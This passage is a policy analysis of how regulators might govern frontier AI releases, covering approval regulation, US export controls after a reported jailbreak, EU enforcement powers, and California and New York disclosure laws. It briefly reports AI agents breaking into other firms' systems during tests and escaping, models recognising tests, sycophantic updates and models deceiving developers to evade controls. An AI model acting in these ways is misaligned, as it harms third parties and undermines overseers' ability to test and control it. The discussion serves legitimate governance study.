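Schuett and colleagues would decide separately for each requirement how specific it should be. A rule can be specific if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. In 2024, they thought regulators could already specify what information companies must report about their models, but they wanted requirements on preventing misuse to stay fairly abstract because the best techniques would probably change. A standards body might set a goal, such as a certain level of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's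 safeguards, and let companies choose how to meet it. By the same reasoning, regulators can write more specific rules for cyberattacks in 2026, but not for manipulation.

One of the proposal's stated assumptions is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That seems right for now, but judging also takes skilled staff. The experts behind the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. If a government can't hire skilled staff, a broad principle may leave companies almost free to do as they like, and a crude rule that an ordinary inspector can check might protect people better.

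Another assumption is that companies' incentives differ from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could support either principles or rules, because a company might interpret a vague principle in its own favour or game a precise rule. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran cleaner during it. The example is relevant to regulating AI models that recognise tests.

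Regulators do not always write more detailed rules as they learn more. The US nuclear regulator began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the detailed rules had been burdensome and not prevented major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, whereas AI regulators do not know more than AI developers.

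The flattering update shows why this plan needs close supervision. OpenAI already had a principle against flattery but no pre-release test to show whether a model followed it. A supervisor enforcing the principle would have had to ask how the company knew its model complied. Once a company had a good answer, such as the test with the two essays, the regulator could require every company to run that test and keep the principle for problems that still had no test.

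## What a regulator can do when the evidence is missing

Suppose a regulator asks a company how it knows that its new model won't help with a cyberattack, and the company has no good answer. The company may have skipped a test, or nobody may have devised one yet. The regulator can block the model's release, penalise the company afterwards, or make it publish what it doesn't know.

The regulator's choice of response determines who bears the burden of the missing evidence. If the regulator refuses to allow a release, the company loses sales and users go without a model that may be harmless. If it relies on penalties, the public bears the risk until somebody investigates. If it relies on disclosure, it mostly leaves customers, journalists and investors to react.

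### Refusing permission

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the strictest option "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?*. The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. This veto gives firms a reason to test more, because the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI companies would probably feel the same pressure, because they replace their models every few months.

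The FDA's veto works because several things are true of medicines. They are much less true of frontier AI.

| What the regulator needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or put into new software |
| Firms it can identify | Development is expensive, and firms must come forward to claim patents | Few developers today, but cheaper training could add many, and firms that build on a model also change its risks |
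| Tests that measure the risks | Doctors know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to count it | Some harms have no known probability, and nobody has imagined others |
| Proof that the tests took place | Firms register drugs before trials in people | Developers share little and may not document their tests fully |
| A way to detect unapproved products | Insurers and licensed doctors rarely deal in them | Large training runs are visible in data centres, but developers can move abroad |

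Carpenter and Ezell consider measurement and enforcement the greatest obstacles. Testers mostly look for harms they have already imagined. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, financial regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

A veto over release would also come too late to prevent some harms. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and hurts nobody, but someone can steal an unreleased model, and in 2026 agents in company tests broke into other firms' systems. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for a large training run or even for operating a large data centre.

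A regulator could allow the release and collect the evidence later, but this approach has a discouraging record for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of these commitments. A maker has much less reason to hurry once its product is on sale.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The US drug law of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. US law began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. Regulators could similarly use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reports, to learn how to define a model and which tests are informative. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge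 that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

Some of that learning has happened since 2024, mainly about cyberattacks. A veto based on cyber tests is therefore more realistic than it was, though one based on persuasion experiments would still be little better than a guess.

### An unwritten veto in the United States

The White House suggested FDA-style vetting of AI models in May 2026. Its executive order of June 2 instead set up a voluntary process for companies to submit models to CAISI, the federal testing centre, before release. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the order's text rules out reading it as a licensing scheme.

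Ten days later, the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Cato explains that the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls some weeks later, and Fable returned with tighter safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models.

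According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, the directive came about because another company found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and reported it to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

Cato objects that nobody outside knew what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than an open one. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but notes that the FDA must at least tie its decisions to specific risks and give public reasons that companies can challenge.

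Officials who hear of a serious flaw may need to act before they can write a standard, and publishing the details of a jailbreak would help attackers. These reasons justify only a short emergency order, and they don't explain why the government gave no reasons once the emergency was over.

Sexton also complains that the government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, although it had similar capabilities. The source Sexton cites compares the two models as coding agents, which weakens the complaint because the government was concerned about how easily someone could get around Fable's safeguards. But without a published test, nobody can show that the government treated the two companies alike.

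Third Way proposes compulsory, independent evaluation of every frontier model before release. A model that failed would stay off the market, though Sexton wants any block to be temporary and reversible where possible. People who defend critical infrastructure would get new models first. CAISI could run the evaluations, but Sexton considers its $15 million budget far too small and asks for at least $100 million a year.

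Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, as two bills by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose. Under their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. Auditors might be better protected from political pressure, but the companies they audit would pay them. Sexton also objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

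The memo calls for an answer on whether a model is safe to release, but it doesn't list the hazards with a test and a pass mark for each. If Congress passed such a law without adding that list, an official at CAISI would have to decide what counts as safe, and companies would have a formal procedure but still not know what evidence they had to provide.

### Penalties in the European Union

The EU does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, but since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for developers. It can demand documents under *Article 91* and test a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, under *Article 92*. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a company to add safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

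The Commission can also fine a company for supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model, even if the model never harms anyone.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the same access a developer's own staff have, including to the model's weights. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This makes secret tests possible, which would make it harder for the developer to train its model on the questions.

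The same regulation gives the Commission a power close to refusal. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, based only on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. A signatory to the EU's code that had run no cyber tests would be an easy case, but a company that had run mediocre tests could argue for months about whether they were "state of the art".

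Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it may learn about tests that a company would rather not disclose.

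OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily supplied documents about the summer's incidents. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The Office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of.

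Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a December 4 Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual sales can earn an extra €300 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model early. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so in purely financial terms the company should wait only if it thinks the chance of that fine is above 50%. Fines also work poorly against the most serious hazards, because they come after the harm and the company may not survive to pay them.

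The chance of getting caught depends on how many staff the regulator has. Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news service Agence Europe before the new powers took effect, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The experts behind the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people working on it.

### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act has several exemptions for research and testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also exempts testing before a model or system goes on the market or into service, and models that companies develop and use solely for scientific research.

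The companies' position is strongest for a model they never meant to sell. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally does not cover purely internal use, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Those conditions are arguable, because a model that helps build the next version of a chatbot might well be essential to that product.

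*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues for wider coverage. Under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. A company that gave its European staff an agent built on an unreleased model could therefore have duties for that model. The exemption for science would seldom apply, because science must be the sole purpose and the Act treats research aimed at a product separately.

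Even on this reading, the Act arguably doesn't cover tests run before any internal use. The case against OpenAI might then depend on whether and where its staff were already using the research model for their work.

The Commission could also base its case on the models that a company does sell. Article 55 applies to them, and the code extends risk assessment to a model's whole life, including development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research.

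The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents' accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even though they reached the real world.

The legal answer may take years, but some American states have meanwhile begun to regulate models before release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that developing a model is one of the activities that trigger an Illinois law, which also provides for annual outside audits, though the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

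### Publishing what is missing

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and choose safeguards, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

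The law does name hazards, through its definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
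- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Manipulation is not on the list, and the law does not name any tests or pass marks. A company could state that it has no reliable test for loss of control and still comply, as long as it described its approach honestly.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

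| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hazards? | Yes | Yes, much the same ones | Yes, four in the code |
| Names a test for each? | No | No | No, but sets general standards for testing |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
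| Can officials stop a release under it? | No | No | In urgent cases, or by requesting restrictions |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of sales for a company with $20 billion in sales. These laws therefore depend on readers noticing a gap and acting on it. A large customer might refuse to buy, or a legislator might ask why one developer tests for a hazard that another ignores.

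Disclosure rules also have gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would fall outside most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident, though a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls might cover it.

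Officials elsewhere may read the reports but be unable to respond. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer, and found that almost every public evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

### Whether to publish the list

Cato and Third Way disagree about how much power the government should have over AI, but both want it to follow written rules. A published list of hazards and tests could have helped in the Fable case. Suppose a rule had required any model with strong hacking skills to withstand two weeks of attacks by an outside team. When a jailbreak was reported, officials could have had the same team attack Fable and GPT-5.5, then restricted whichever failed. Anthropic would have known what to fix, and outsiders could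 have checked whether politics had influenced the result.

Developers that knew the test before they began training could also plan for it and build the safeguards early, as Anthropic did when it published its security plans months before it needed them.

One argument against a published list is that the tests go out of date. Formal rules change slowly, and Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. The law could name only the hazards and leave the tests to a separate list, as the EU's code could. Each test could expire after perhaps six months. A company that started training a model in January wouldn't know the exact test it would face in September, but it would know the hazard and roughly what kind of attack to expect.

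A list can also encourage compliance for show. If passing the listed tests guarantees permission, companies will prepare for those tests and may neglect everything else. The regulator therefore needs some power to stop a model for an unlisted reason. This restores part of the discretion that Cato fears, so the law should require written reasons within days, an expiry date for the order and a right to appeal to a court, which could examine the officials' judgement.

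Established companies may also gain an advantage. If a full evaluation costs €5 million, a company with annual sales of €20 billion would spend 0.025 percent of them on it, while one with sales of €50 million would spend 10 percent. Large companies can also send experts to help write the tests. Exempting small developers, as California largely does, lowers their costs, but one of them could then build a dangerous model without having to test it. A public body could instead pay for their tests.

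Unwritten rules probably favour large companies even more, though. A start-up can read a published test, but it can't easily arrange a meeting at the White House. In the Fable case, a warning from another company led to the restrictions, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get them lifted.

Publishing the list would also make it easier to choose a fair consequence, because everyone could see whether a test existed. If a company has skipped a published cyber test, refusing permission is a mild response, since the company can run the test and reapply in a few weeks. For manipulation, no test can yet show that a model is safe enough, and refusing every model until such a test exists would be an indefinite ban. The regulator could reasonably require only disclosure for manipulation, with heavy fines for companies that conceal what they know.
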